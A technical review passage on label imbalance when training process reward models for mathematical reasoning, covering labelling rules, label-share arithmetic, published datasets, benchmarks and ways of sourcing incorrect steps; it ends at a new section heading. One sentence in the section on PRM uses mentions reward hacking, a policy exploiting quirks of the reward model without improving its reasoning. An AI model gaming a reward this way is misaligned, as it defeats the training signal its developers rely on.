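# Label imbalance and the sourcing of incorrect steps in training process reward models

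## Step labels, and why correct ones outnumber incorrect ones

A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a chain of written reasoning, given the problem and the steps before it. The reasoning usually comes from a large language model solving a mathematics problem, and the score is a number between 0 and 1 that estimates whether the step is correct. An outcome reward model, the simpler alternative, gives one score to the whole solution. Step scores show where a solution went wrong, but training a PRM requires solutions in which every step, or at least every step up to the first mistake, is labeled.

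Most of those labels are positive, which means they mark the step as correct. Negative labels, which mark it as incorrect, are much rarer, mainly because the model that writes the training solutions (the generator) is usually capable enough to get most steps right. Researchers have addressed this label imbalance in four ways: choosing which of the generator's mistakes to label, adding mistakes made by other models, balancing the labels already collected, or constructing difficult incorrect steps. Most researchers adopted one of these practices without arguing that it was better than the other three.

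### How a PRM learns, and what it is for

Developers build a PRM by fine-tuning a pretrained language model. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, the OpenAI paper behind the best-known set of human step labels, had the model predict a label after the last token of each step, so that a single pass over a solution yields all its step scores. The usual training loss is binary cross-entropy. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Athena*, a paper on PRMs for problems that combine text and images, write it in essentially this form for a solution of K steps:

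$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left[\,y_i \log r_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-r_i)\,\right]$$

Here $r_i$ is the PRM's score for step i, and $y_i$ is 1 if the step's label is positive and 0 if it is negative. For a positive step only the first term counts, so a score of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 and a score of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30. For a negative step the two losses are swapped. Every label has the same weight in the sum, so the proportions matter. If 98 labels in 100 are positive, a PRM that has learned nothing about mathematics minimizes the loss by giving every step a score of 0.98.

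The simplest use of a trained PRM is best-of-N. The policy, the model whose outputs the PRM scores in use, writes N solutions to a problem, and best-of-N selects the one with the highest score. The policy may differ from the generator. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the step scores to get a solution's score, while Wang and colleagues used the lowest step score. With the product, Lightman and colleagues' PRM picked a solution with the right answer for 78.2% of 500 held-out problems from MATH, a set of competition problems, choosing from 1,860 solutions per problem.

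Guided search uses the scores earlier, while the policy is still generating a solution. In beam search, for example, the program scores several partial solutions, drops the weak ones and extends the rest. In reinforcement learning, the step scores serve as rewards for training the policy. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes these dense rewards as a remedy for the sparse signal from a final answer. A known risk is reward hacking, in which the policy learns to exploit quirks of the reward model without improving its reasoning.

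### Two meanings of a positive label

A positive label can mean that the step is mathematically correct or that the solution can still succeed from there. A PRM trained on labels of the second kind estimates the chance of eventually reaching the right answer. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, note that the literature uses the name PRM for both. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, object to the second meaning, arguing that a step's correctness should not depend on who continues from it.

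An example from Wang and colleagues shows how the two meanings can differ. The problem asks for two perfect squares that differ by 133 and have the smallest possible sum. One step incorrectly factors 133 as 13 × 10. A weak model that continued from this step kept the mistake and reached a wrong answer. A strong model detected that the unknowns would not be whole numbers, went back to the real factor pairs (133 × 1 and 19 × 7) and reached the right answer, 205. The step is incorrect, but a solution containing it can still succeed if a strong enough model completes it.

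### How the labelling rule shapes the labels

Human labellers judge the step itself. In the OpenAI project, they chose among three labels. A neutral step is appropriate, correct and easy to verify, a positive step also makes progress, and every other step is negative. A negative label can therefore mark an unreasonable step as well as a false one. For most of the project, labelling stopped at the first negative step. Lightman and colleagues did this to keep the comparison with outcome reward models clean and to reduce the work, since labellers then only had to find each solution's first mistake. Gadetsky and colleagues give another reason: the correctness of later steps can become ambiguous after a first error.

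Stopping early also changes the loss. For a solution whose first error is at step j, the log-likelihood that Gadetsky and colleagues give is

$$\log p(j) = \log(1-r_j) + \sum_{t<j}\log r_t$$

which is the cross-entropy sum with its sign reversed, cut off after step j. A wrong solution contributes exactly one negative term, however long it is and however many further mistakes it contains.

Monte Carlo labelling needs no human annotators. A model, the completer, writes T continuations from a step, and a program counts how many reach the right final answer. The soft label is the fraction of continuations that succeed. The hard label is 1 if at least one succeeds and 0 if none does.

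The hard rule often gives wrong steps positive labels. If a completer recovers from a wrong step one time in ten, the step gets a positive label with probability $1-0.9^8$, or 57%, when eight continuations are sampled. If the completer recovers one time in four, the probability is 90%. On difficult problems, the rule also gives correct steps negative labels. A correct step from which the completer succeeds only one time in twenty gets a negative label 66% of the time. Wrong steps get positive labels more often when the completer is stronger. Wang and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B as the completer, a type of model that reasons at length and often corrects itself, and more than 98% of steps got positive labels. Better models can therefore worsen the imbalance both by making fewer mistakes as generators and by recovering from more mistakes as completers.

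Estimates of how often hard Monte Carlo labels match human labels vary considerably. Wang and colleagues compared them on 50 problems from PRM800K, the OpenAI set, and found 78% to 85% agreement for four completers used individually. Where a weak and a strong completer gave the same label, agreement with the human labels rose to about 94%, and they filtered their own training set this way. Xie and colleagues tested seven Qwen models on another subset of PRM800K and found only 61% to 67% agreement. These percentages are hard to judge without knowing the mix of labels in each subset. On PRM800K as a whole, by Wang and colleagues' count, labeling every step acceptable would match the human labels about 88% of the time.

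The threshold for a positive label also affects the balance. Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *STEPWISER*, point out that the hard rule gives a positive label both to a step that raises the chance of success from 10% to 50% and to one that lowers it from 60% to 55%. One of their alternatives labels a step positive only if the success rate after it, divided by the rate before it, exceeds a threshold. This produces more negative labels from the same solutions, although "negative" now means something like "unhelpful".

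The labeling rule that takes the least work marks every step as correct if the final answer is right and incorrect if it is wrong. *FreePRM* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) starts from these pseudo-labels. They mislabel correct early steps in failed solutions, as well as mistakes in solutions that still reach the right answer. To reduce the effect of these errors, the method has the PRM output a buffer probability in addition to those for "right" and "wrong", which can absorb part of the target when a label looks doubtful.

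### The arithmetic of label shares

A simple model shows how much of the imbalance comes from the generator and how much from the rule. In this model, each step of an L-step solution fails independently with probability e. If labelling stops at the first error, a labeller reaches a step only when all earlier steps were correct, so each label is negative with probability e. A solution yields on average $1-(1-e)^L$ negative labels and $\left(1-(1-e)^L\right)/e$ labels in total, and the ratio of the two is e for any length. If the generator improves from e = 0.10 to e = 0.02, the negative share falls from 10% to 2%.

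If we label only the wrong solutions, each has exactly one negative label, so the share of negative labels is one divided by the average position of the first error. For ten-step solutions, that position is 5.33 at e = 0.02 and 4.65 at e = 0.10, which gives shares of about 19% and 22%. The generator's error rate therefore has little effect on the share. As e approaches zero, the first error becomes equally likely at every position, and the share approaches 2/(L+1), which is 18% for ten steps. The error rate has a larger effect on how many solutions the generator must write. About two in three ten-step solutions contain an error at e = 0.10, but fewer than one in five do at e = 0.02, so the better generator has to write three to four times as many solutions for each wrong one.

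The other rules fit the same model if we also assume that a completer never recovers from an error and never fails after a correct step, and that a solution with an error always ends in a wrong answer.

| Rule, for ten-step solutions | Negative share at e = 0.10 | Negative share at e = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at the first error, all solutions | 10% | 2% |
| Stop at the first error, wrong solutions only | 22% | 19% |
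| Label every step, negative from the first error on | 41% | 10% |
| Copy the final answer's label to every step | 65% | 18% |

The third row idealizes Monte Carlo labelling, and its figures would be lower with a real completer, which sometimes recovers from an error. The share in the last row is high partly because some of the labels are wrong. At e = 0.02, an average of 4.3 of the ten negative labels in a failed solution belong to steps before the first error. Real mistakes also cluster in hard problems, and the model does not include this effect.

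### What the published sets contain

None of the published sets comes near 2%. For PRM800K, this is partly because OpenAI showed its labellers mostly solutions with wrong final answers. The Wang et al. and Xiong et al. sets have Monte Carlo labels on every step, though a "step" in the Xiong et al. set is a longer chunk of reasoning that the model marks off itself. Outside mathematics, annotators for *From Faithfulness to Correctness* (Ma, Shi et al., 2025) checked 93,322 sentences in answers to queries from a Tencent search engine.

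| Set | Labelling | Correct | Neutral | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRM800K, count by Lightman and colleagues | people, mostly to the first error | 73.1% | not given | not given |
| PRM800K, count by Wang and colleagues | the same | 76% | 12% | 12% |
| MC-300K, Wang and colleagues | Monte Carlo | 81% | none | 19% |
| Athena-5K, Wang and colleagues | Monte Carlo, two completers agreeing | 79% | none | 21% |
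| StepWiser, Xiong and colleagues | Monte Carlo, generator Qwen2.5-1.5B | 70.2% | none | 29.8% |
| TRM, Ma and colleagues | people, every sentence | 86.86% | none | 13.14% |

The StepWiser set has the largest share of incorrect steps, and its generator is a small model with 1.5 billion parameters. This is consistent with the arithmetic, but the sets differ in too many other ways for the comparison to be strong evidence.

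In PRM800K, 73.1% of the steps are correct, but only 14.2% of the solutions are. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) offer two explanations for this mismatch in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*: correct answers are easier to collect, and one wrong step is enough to make a whole solution wrong. The first cannot be right for PRM800K, where about 86% of the solutions are wrong, but the second is enough to explain the mismatch. The labelling procedure can also change the figures greatly, as the project's two phases show. In the short first phase, labellers judged several alternative next steps at each point and continued from an acceptable one. Of those solutions, 85.1% ended correctly, but only 58.6% of the steps were correct because the rejected alternatives also counted. In the second phase, labellers judged whole solutions and stopped at the first error. Only 13.2% of those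 solutions ended correctly, but 74.1% of the steps were correct.

The two counts of PRM800K disagree, probably because they treat neutral labels differently. By Wang and colleagues' figures, the correct share would be 88% if neutral steps counted as correct and 86% if they were left out. The OpenAI count gives 73.1%, so it seems to group neutral steps with incorrect ones in the remaining 26.9%. The labelling rule supports this. The second phase allows at most one negative label per solution, and so at most 75,000 in the training set. The first phase, with about 40,000 labels, can add about 17,000. Together these make up 11.5% of 800,000 labels, close to the 12% that Wang and colleagues report and far below 26.9%. Treating the whole remainder as incorrect steps would therefore more than double the real number.

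Neutral labels do not explain the remaining three-point gap between 73.1% and 76%. OpenAI released 1,085,590 labels but trained on the roughly 800,000 that remained after it removed quality-control items and unfinished tasks. The gap could exist because the two counts cover different versions, but neither paper states which version its count covers.

### Measures and benchmarks

To count a PRM's mistakes, one picks a threshold, say 0.5, and treats every step that scores above it as accepted. The true positive rate is the share of correct steps that the PRM accepts, and the false negative rate is the share of correct steps that it rejects. The false positive rate is the share of incorrect steps that it accepts, and the true negative rate is the share of incorrect steps that it rejects. Each rate covers only one class of steps, so the class proportions do not affect it. They do affect overall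 accuracy, since a PRM that accepts every step is 98% accurate on a set with 2% incorrect steps.

The area under the ROC curve (AUC) doesn't require choosing a threshold. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold, and the area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct step scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUC measures discrimination, or how reliably the scores rank correct steps above incorrect ones, so halving every score would not change it.

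A PRM is well calibrated when its scores match how often steps are correct, so about 80% of the steps it scores at 0.8 should be correct. To compute the expected calibration error, one sorts the steps into bins by score, takes the absolute difference between the average score and the share of correct steps in each bin, and averages these differences, weighting each bin by its number of steps. The Brier score is the mean of $(r_i-y_i)^2$ over all steps, so lower is better, and it reflects both calibration and discrimination. On a set with 98% positive labels, the PRM that gives every step 0.98 has an expected calibration error of zero and a Brier score of 0.02. Both look excellent, but its AUC is 0.5 because it cannot tell correct steps from incorrect ones.

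F1, a common metric in this literature, is a harmonic mean, usually of precision and recall. For incorrect steps, precision is the share of rejected steps that are incorrect, and recall is the share of incorrect steps that the PRM rejects. F1 can differ greatly between the correct and incorrect classes. Ma and colleagues trained an ordinary PRM as a baseline, and its F1 was 0.93 on correct sentences and 0.32 on incorrect ones.

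Song, Su and colleagues built PRMBench, a benchmark published in 2025, by having a language model rewrite correct solutions from PRM800K to contain chosen kinds of mistakes. Its main score, PRMScore, is the average of two F1 scores, one for correct and one for incorrect steps, and it can hide large differences in behaviour. In a table by Agrawal and colleagues, Qwen-PRM-7B accepts 69% of the incorrect steps and ThinkPRM-7B accepts 49%. Qwen-PRM-7B still has a slightly higher PRMScore, 65.5 compared with 64.3, because it also accepts more of the correct steps.

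The errors in ProcessBench occurred naturally in solutions that various language models wrote to problems from four mathematics sets, ranging from school arithmetic (GSM8K) through MATH to olympiad level. Annotations give the position of the first mistake in each solution or mark the solution as free of mistakes. ProcessBench defines F1 in its own way, as the harmonic mean of a PRM's accuracy on solutions with an error, where it must find the exact first wrong step, and its accuracy on solutions without one. Sun and colleagues describe the two groups as solutions with wrong and right final answers, while Gadetsky and colleagues describe them as solutions with and without a mistake. The second description fits the annotations better, and the two differ when a solution reaches the right answer through a faulty step. The harmonic mean is low if either accuracy is low, so a PRM that never reported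 an error would score zero. Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B, a PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels, gets 91.7% of the error-free GSM8K solutions right and 32.4% of the faulty ones, for an F1 of 47.9.

The labelling rule noticeably affects scores on this measure. Sun and colleagues list PRMs based on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an average F1 of 56.5 after training on the human labels of PRM800K and 28.9 after training on the Monte Carlo labels of the Math-Shepherd set. Their own method, which uses only final answers, reached 53.0. The copied labels alone do not explain that score. In a test on a fifth of the data, training on them alone gave 28.5, and the score rose to 49.1 only when the training also applied the buffer at random and put extra weight on the last step.

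## The case for choosing which of one generator's mistakes to label

A developer whose training data contain too few incorrect steps can keep the same generator and choose more carefully which of its solutions to label. The best-known example is PRM800K, for which Lightman and colleagues took all the solutions from one model, a fine-tuned version of GPT-4, and mostly showed their labellers wrong solutions that the current PRM had rated highly. They explain their use of a single generator only briefly, saying they wanted "to maximize the value of our limited human-data resource". They did not compare this approach with adding other models' mistakes, so the strongest case for it must draw on their other results and on later work.

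### Why one generator might be enough

Labelling steps takes a lot of work. In *VisualPRM*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) had 13 people label 26,950 steps for a benchmark of problems with images. This took three days, or about 690 steps per person per day. At that pace, one person would need about six working years to produce the 1,085,590 labels that OpenAI released. Labelling with models also takes a lot of computation. In *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025) estimate that generating the labels for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a well-known PRM, took more than 17 billion tokens. On a fixed budget, each label for another model's mistake leaves one fewer for the generator's own mistakes.

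The generator's own mistakes are also the ones that matter if the PRM will judge only that model's solutions. Lightman and colleagues tested their PRM this way, using best-of-N over solutions from the same generator. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) instead used PRM800K, which labels GPT-4's solutions, to train a PRM for PaLM 2, a Google model. The researchers found the data "largely ineffective", since even best-of-N was enough to exploit the PRM's errors. They suspected that GPT-4's solutions differed too much from PaLM 2's. But when they switched to PaLM 2's own solutions, they also replaced human labels with Monte Carlo labels, so the change doesn't isolate the effect of the generator.

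The remaining argument is that which incorrect steps are labeled matters more than how many. The cross-entropy loss makes this plausible. Its derivative with respect to the PRM's raw output, before conversion to a probability, is $r-y$, the score minus the label. Incorrect steps have a label of 0, so a convincing mistake scored 0.9 contributes nine times as much to this gradient as an obvious one scored 0.1.

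### How OpenAI chose convincing wrong answers

About 95% of PRM800K comes from the project's second phase, which ran in ten rounds. In each round, the generator wrote N solutions per problem, a program checked the final answers, and the current PRM ranked the solutions. Labellers received mostly the highest-ranked solutions with wrong answers, which Lightman and colleagues call convincing wrong-answer solutions. Between rounds, the researchers retrained the PRM on all the labels collected so far. They tried selecting the top K solutions for each problem and the top K across the whole set. The second method let some problems supply more solutions than others.

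The final answer provides a check on the PRM without any step labels. If the answer is marked wrong but the PRM rates the solution highly, the PRM has overrated at least one step, unless the grading program has misgraded a right answer, as occasionally happens. The labeller only has to find the overrated step. The selection rule includes no similar way to find correct steps that the PRM underrates.

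One mistake that even the final PRM failed to detect shows how convincing a wrong step can be. Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball back. The task is to find the probability that the two bags end up with the same contents. The generator correctly counted 30 possible outcomes, then counted five favourable ones, one per colour, and answered 1/6. But Bob's bag holds two balls of the colour that Alice moved, and he can return either one, so there are ten favourable outcomes and the answer is 1/3.

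### Why wrong solutions came with more correct steps

Far fewer solutions ended correctly in the second phase than in the first (13.2% against 85.1%), but a larger share of steps was correct (74.1% against 58.6%) because the labelling procedure had also changed. First-phase labellers steered solutions away from errors and could write a step themselves if every candidate was negative, but the candidates they rejected stayed in the data. In the second phase, a wrong solution contributed a single negative label, only about one label in twelve.

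The comparison between phases therefore doesn't show that choosing wrong solutions reduces the share of incorrect steps. Under the second phase's stopping rule, choosing them should increase that share, because fully correct solutions contribute no negative labels. In the ten-step model above, it raised the share from 2% to 19% for the better generator.

Lightman and colleagues write that their smaller experiments suggest the strategy improves performance "despite the resulting imbalance in the dataset". This probably refers to the excess of wrong solutions, which the strategy itself produced, rather than the excess of correct steps.

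### The small-scale test

Human labels were too expensive for a full-scale comparison of selection rules, so Lightman and colleagues simulated one. They used models pretrained with about 200 times less compute than GPT-4 and labeled solutions with their large PRM. They trained a small PRM, the selector, on one solution per problem and used it to score 1,000 solutions per problem. For each training set, they chose the most convincing wrong-answer solutions for 80% of the data and the most convincing of the rest, whether right or wrong, for the other 20%.

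The large PRM then labelled the chosen solutions up to the first negative step. Because it was slightly biased towards positive labels, the researchers counted a step as negative whenever the large PRM gave the negative label a probability above 20%. They trained new small PRMs on these sets and compared their best-of-500 performance with that of PRMs trained on uniformly sampled solutions. They estimated from the slopes of the fitted lines that selection made labelling about 2.6 times as data-efficient.

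The PRM trained on the largest selected set, with 200 solutions per problem, performed slightly below the trend. Lightman and colleagues' best explanation is a lack of diversity, since 200 is a fifth of the 1,000 solutions available for each problem. They also tried retraining the selector as labels accumulated, but the process was unstable for reasons they could not diagnose, and the resulting PRMs were no better. The human project retrained its PRM between all ten rounds, and the small-scale test gives no support for doing so.

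Using a PRM as the labeller adds another uncertainty. The PRM would give a positive label to a mistake like the one about Bob's bag, and selecting convincing mistakes may pick out more of these cases than uniform sampling does.

The bigger gap for the question of imbalance is that no run varied the label ratio alone. The selected sets had more wrong solutions than expected in uniform samples, and their mistakes were also more convincing. A set with the same number of wrong solutions, chosen at random, would have separated the two effects. As it stands, the gain of 2.6 times could come from more convincing mistakes or from a larger number of them. The 20% share was partly meant to avoid too many wrong solutions, but Lightman and colleagues report no other mix.

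### Choosing by uncertainty

Duan and colleagues later tested a rule that does not need the final answer. They started with 100,000 solutions from one generator, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, and trained a PRM with several output heads that score each step separately. The rule sent a solution to the labeller, the reasoning model QwQ-32B, if the heads' average score was too close to the middle or their scores differed too much. It checked every step up to the first one that the PRM scored as wrong.

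With half the labels, this PRM reached an average F1 of 0.673 on ProcessBench, about the same as with the full set, and beat random selection by 3.3 points. In a larger run with solutions from two Qwen generators, Duan and colleagues found that 256,000 solutions from the selected pool again gave better results than the same number from the whole pool. This supports careful selection, but they didn't hold the label mix constant either.

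The two rules can also rank the same solution differently. If every head scores every step of a wrong solution near 1, the uncertainty rule skips it, while OpenAI's rule would put it at the top of the list.

### Mixed solutions and unreliable positive labels

*Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to separating the choice of solutions from the label ratio. Its dataset, VisualPRM400K-v1.1, contains 565,096 solutions to problems with images, written by models of the InternVL2.5 family. The study therefore tests selection within one model family, which is slightly broader than one generator. Each step is labeled using 16 Monte Carlo continuations and counts as positive if at least one succeeds. Only 3.57% of the steps are negative, and 7.67% of the solutions contain both positive and negative steps.

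They compared several ways of keeping a quarter of the solutions. The F1 scores below are for PRMs built on InternVL2.5-8B and tested on VisualProcessBench, the human-labelled benchmark from the *VisualPRM* project.

| Solutions kept | Negative steps | Average success rate of continuations | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3.57% | 0.857 | 65.12 |
| Random quarter | 3.61% | 0.859 | 63.37 |
| Quarter with the lowest success rates | 12.57% | 0.601 | 64.18 |
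| Quarter favouring solutions with both labels | 11.02% | 0.716 | 64.70 |
| Quarter with the most reliable positive labels | not given | not given | 62.75 |
| Quarter chosen by mix and reliability together | not given | not given | 65.46 |

The low-success and mixed quarters have similar shares of negative steps, but the mixed one scores half a point higher. Both score higher than the random quarter, so a larger share of negative steps may help as well. But these differences are small. With a second base model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a random 15% of the data scored 2.2 points lower than a random 10%, which gives some idea of how much results vary by chance.

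A change to the labelling rule gives better evidence that extra negative labels don't help by themselves. F1 on the full data fell from 65.12 to 64.26 when Li and colleagues required more than one successful continuation for a positive label, and to 63.02 when they required more than two. Each change turned some positive labels into negative ones, so the data became more balanced while the PRM got worse. They attribute the drop to the stricter rule mislabelling correct steps in hard problems.

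Li and colleagues also offer a theory of why mixed solutions should be informative. They model the PRM as a logistic regression and compare it with an ideal teacher that knows the probability q that a step is correct. If the PRM already matches the teacher, the average squared size of the gradient from one label is

$$q(1-q)\,\lVert\phi\rVert^2$$

where $\phi$ is the PRM's internal representation of the step. The factor $q(1-q)$ is 0.25 when the label could go either way and about 0.02 when q is 0.98, so a predictable label provides little information. If labels are flipped at random with probability $\eta$, the factor becomes $(1-4\eta)\,q(1-q)+\eta$. At q = 0.98 and a flip rate of 10%, it rises to 0.11, but almost all of that is noise.

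Since nobody can observe q, Li and colleagues use p, the share of positive labels in a solution. They prove that, with independent and noise-free labels, the expected value of $p(1-p)$ is close to $\bar q(1-\bar q)$, where $\bar q$ is the average of q over the solution's steps. But $\bar q(1-\bar q)$ is only an upper bound on the average information per step. A solution with four certainly correct steps and six certainly wrong ones has $p(1-p)=0.24$, yet none of its labels is uncertain. Monte Carlo labels often follow this pattern because one mistake can spoil every later step. Mixed solutions can therefore be informative, but the proof doesn't establish that they are, so the case for choosing them depends on the experiments.

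The theory also covers positive labels that rest on one or two lucky continuations. Li and colleagues prove, under a standard statistical model, that the more continuations succeed, the less likely the step's true success rate is to be below any chosen threshold. For example, if all success rates are equally likely beforehand and the threshold is 25%, a step's true rate has a 95% chance of being below the threshold when one of its 16 continuations succeeds, and about a 1% chance when eight do.

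Their selection rule, the Balanced-Information Score, combines the two ideas:

$$\text{BIS} = \left(p(1-p)+0.05\right)R$$

R is the average success rate of the positive steps, or 1 if there are none. In one solution, the generator had to find the zero of a line through two given points. It set up the equations correctly but miscalculated the slope as 3 instead of 2. The four steps before the error have success rates of about 0.9, the six from the error onward have success rates of 0, and the solution's score is 0.258. A geometry solution with six positive steps, each with one success in 16, scores only 0.017.

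The score doesn't measure whether a mistake fools the PRM, which is what OpenAI selected for. It also suits data with labels on every step. If labelling stops at the first error, each wrong solution has one negative label, and the mix term mostly rewards early errors.

Training InternVL2.5-8B on the best-scoring 10% of the solutions gave an F1 of 65.46, compared with 65.12 for all the data and 62.86 for a random 10%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B needed 25% to come within 0.04 points of its full-data result. The rule reduces training but not labelling, since it can only rank solutions that already have Monte Carlo labels. OpenAI, by contrast, selected solutions before the expensive labelling.

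About 89% of the solutions in VisualProcessBench come from models outside the InternVL family, so those F1 scores are weak evidence of how well a PRM judges solutions from its own generator. Li and colleagues' best-of-16 test is closer to that use because its policy is InternVL2.5-8B. On four benchmarks, accuracy was 0.7 to 2.0 points higher with the PRM trained on the selected quarter than with the one trained on all the data, and 0.8 to 1.6 points higher than with the one trained on a random quarter.

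## The case for adding mistakes made by other models

Selecting among one generator's mistakes works only if that generator makes enough of them. A strong model may solve an easy problem correctly every time, leaving no incorrect steps to select. The labelling method in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026), for example, needs four wrong answers per problem from the model itself. When the model keeps answering correctly, the method creates wrong answers by changing an operator or flipping a sign.

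A weaker model, or just a different one, can supply the missing incorrect steps from its own attempts at the problem. Few researchers who use several generators argue for the practice at length, and fewer have tested it.

### What a second model adds

Suppose two models write equally many ten-step solutions, and one gets 2% of its steps wrong and the other 10%. If labelling stops at the first error, adding the weaker model's solutions raises the share of negative labels from 2% to about 5%. If every step from the first error on counts as negative, the share rises from 10% to 26%. The combined share always lies between the shares of the two models, so when labelling stops at the first error, an even split of labels would require a model that gets more than half of its steps wrong. If labellers see only wrong solutions, adding the second model hardly changes the share, because the share then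 barely depends on the error rate.

Labels can also be imbalanced within each problem, even if they balance overall. A strong generator may produce only correct steps on easy problems, and a weak one may fail every time on hard ones. A PRM could then predict many of the labels from the problem's difficulty, without checking the step. Two generators of different strength are more likely to produce both correct and incorrect steps on the same problem. This is probably the best reason to use more than one generator, and it applies even where the overall share of incorrect steps barely changes.

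Other models may also contribute different kinds of mistakes, though the evidence is indirect. Sun, Du and colleagues (2025), in *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model*, located the first error in 22,000 wrong solutions. They measured a problem's difficulty by how rarely their models solved it, and found that first errors came earlier in hard problems than in easy ones. They had expected this because easy problems often produce calculation slips near the end. More problems are hard for a weaker model, so it should contribute more early mistakes, but the study did not compare generators.

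Using a weaker model also saves compute, but how much depends on whether the correct solutions are labelled. In the ten-step example, the better model writes about 5.5 solutions, or 55 steps, for each wrong one, and the weaker model writes about 1.5 solutions, or 15 steps. Monte Carlo labelling with eight continuations per step takes about 360 more steps for each solution labelled. If a program discards solutions with right answers before labelling, the weaker model therefore saves only about a tenth of the total, assuming that all the models use the same compute per step. If the developer labels every solution, the weaker model saves almost three quarters, because most of the labels would otherwise go to the better model's correct solutions.

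### GPT-3.5, Abel-7B and the PSPO labels

Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *PSPO*, give the clearest example of adding other models to correct an imbalance. They wanted a reward model for six sets of quantitative questions, most of which ask whether one statement containing numbers follows from another. Their paper calls this collection MATH, but it is not the set of competition problems with the same name. The steps that GPT-3.5 wrote were mostly correct, so they added solutions from other models, including Abel-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned for mathematics. The only reason they give is that training a robust reward model "requires a balanced label distribution".

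People labelled the steps with the correct answers available, using nearly the same three labels as in the OpenAI project. The first row below gives the total counts for the six sets, and the second gives the counts after Li, Liang and colleagues duplicated the rarer labels.

| | Positive | Neutral | Negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels from people | 20,664 (60.4%) | 3,436 (10.0%) | 10,110 (29.6%) | 34,210 |
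| After duplication | 16,587 (37.8%) | 11,072 (25.2%) | 16,236 (37.0%) | 43,895 |

The added models did not balance the labels by themselves, since about 60% were still positive. It is unclear how much they changed the balance, because the paper has no separate counts for GPT-3.5. In total, 29.6% of the labels were negative, almost the same as the 29.8% that Xiong and colleagues got from a single small generator, though they used other problems and Monte Carlo labels. The negative share ranged from 20% to 40% across the six sets, so the choice of problems may matter about as much as the choice of models.

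The researchers report replicating neutral and negative steps "2-3 times" and setting aside 20% of the data for testing. But judging by the final counts, each negative step seems to appear twice in the training data and each neutral step four times. The 16,587 positive steps are 80.3% of the original number, which suggests they were split but not copied. The 16,236 negative steps are twice 8,118, or 80.3% of the original negative labels, and the 11,072 neutral steps are four times 2,768, or 80.6% of the original neutral labels. "Three times" could describe the neutral steps if it means three extra copies, but then the negative steps got only one.

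These figures also suggest that the researchers separated the test data before copying, which keeps copies of the same step from appearing in both the training and test data. Training ran for ten epochs, or passes through the data, so the reward model would have trained on each neutral step about 40 times. The table of labels lists 36,222 steps in total, 2,012 more than the sum of the counts for each label, and the paper does not explain the difference.

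Li, Liang and colleagues report no run without the added models or without the duplication. Their ablation instead removes the nonlinear part of the reward formula. They therefore claim that balanced labels help, but they don't measure the effect, and the improvements they report for the whole system could have other causes.

Abel-7B's mistakes may also have helped for a reason unrelated to label balance. Abel-7B was the policy later trained with the reward model, so its mistakes were the kind the reward model would have to score.

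### Pools of generators

Sun, Du and colleagues built a more deliberate mixture, Epic50k, from 3,500 MATH problems. They matched the generators to the difficulty of the problems, using Llama 3 8B for the two easiest of the five levels and Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 7B for the other three. For each problem, they kept two correct and six incorrect solutions, chosen to be as different from each other as possible. The set has 50,000 labelled steps, about half of them incorrect.

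The researchers probably did not need a mixture of models to get that ratio. Solutions in the set average ten steps, and the labelling scheme that Sun, Du and colleagues describe counts every step after the first error as incorrect. If six of every eight solutions are wrong, then under the simple error model 43% of steps would be labelled incorrect for a generator that fails on 2% of its steps, and 48% for one that fails on 10%. Selecting wrong solutions and labelling everything after the error as incorrect would therefore almost balance the set with either generator alone. However, the set has only 50,000 steps, while eight ten-step solutions to each of 3,500 problems would contain about 280,000. The researchers do not explain the difference, and whatever reduced the number of steps may also have changed the ratio.

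Epic50k did well for its size. Sun, Du and colleagues trained PRMs from the same 1.5-billion-parameter base model on different datasets and had them choose among 128 solutions to each test problem. With Gemma 2 2B as the policy, accuracy was 38.0% with Epic50k, 35.8% with PRM800K and 34.6% with Math-Shepherd. With Gemma 2 9B, PRM800K was slightly ahead of Epic50k (62.2% against 61.8%). On ProcessBench, Epic50k's average F1 was 35.5, compared with 26.6 for Math-Shepherd and 41.1 for PRM800K. But Epic50k differs from Math-Shepherd in its generators, label ratio and labelling rule, and any of these could explain the improvement. Epic50k's rule gives a step a positive label only if the estimated chance of success after it is more than half the chance before the solution began, so one lucky continuation is usually not enough.

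In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) on Alibaba's Qwen team collected about 500,000 problems and generated six to eight solutions to each, using a mix of Qwen2-Math and Qwen2.5-Math models with 7 and 72 billion parameters. They say they mixed models for diversity and do not mention label balance. They labeled each step by generating eight continuations from it, then removed all steps after the first incorrect one, which lowers the share of negative labels.

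Developers who use several generators must also decide which model's continuations determine a Monte Carlo label. Zhang and colleagues used a Qwen2.5-Math model of the same size as the generator. The same step could therefore get a negative label in a 7B model's solution and a positive one in a 72B model's solution, because the larger model recovers from mistakes more often. Sun, Du and colleagues avoided this by averaging the estimates of two completers for every solution. Human labels, as in the PSPO data, also avoid it. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025) lists not overfitting a PRM to one policy as an advantage of human annotation, though such annotation is expensive.

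Some projects use several models to check labels. *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code* (2025) kept only the steps for which all its models agreed on the location of the error. This should make the labels more reliable, but it may also remove the less obvious mistakes, since models are most likely to disagree on those.

### A stronger model where the first one fails

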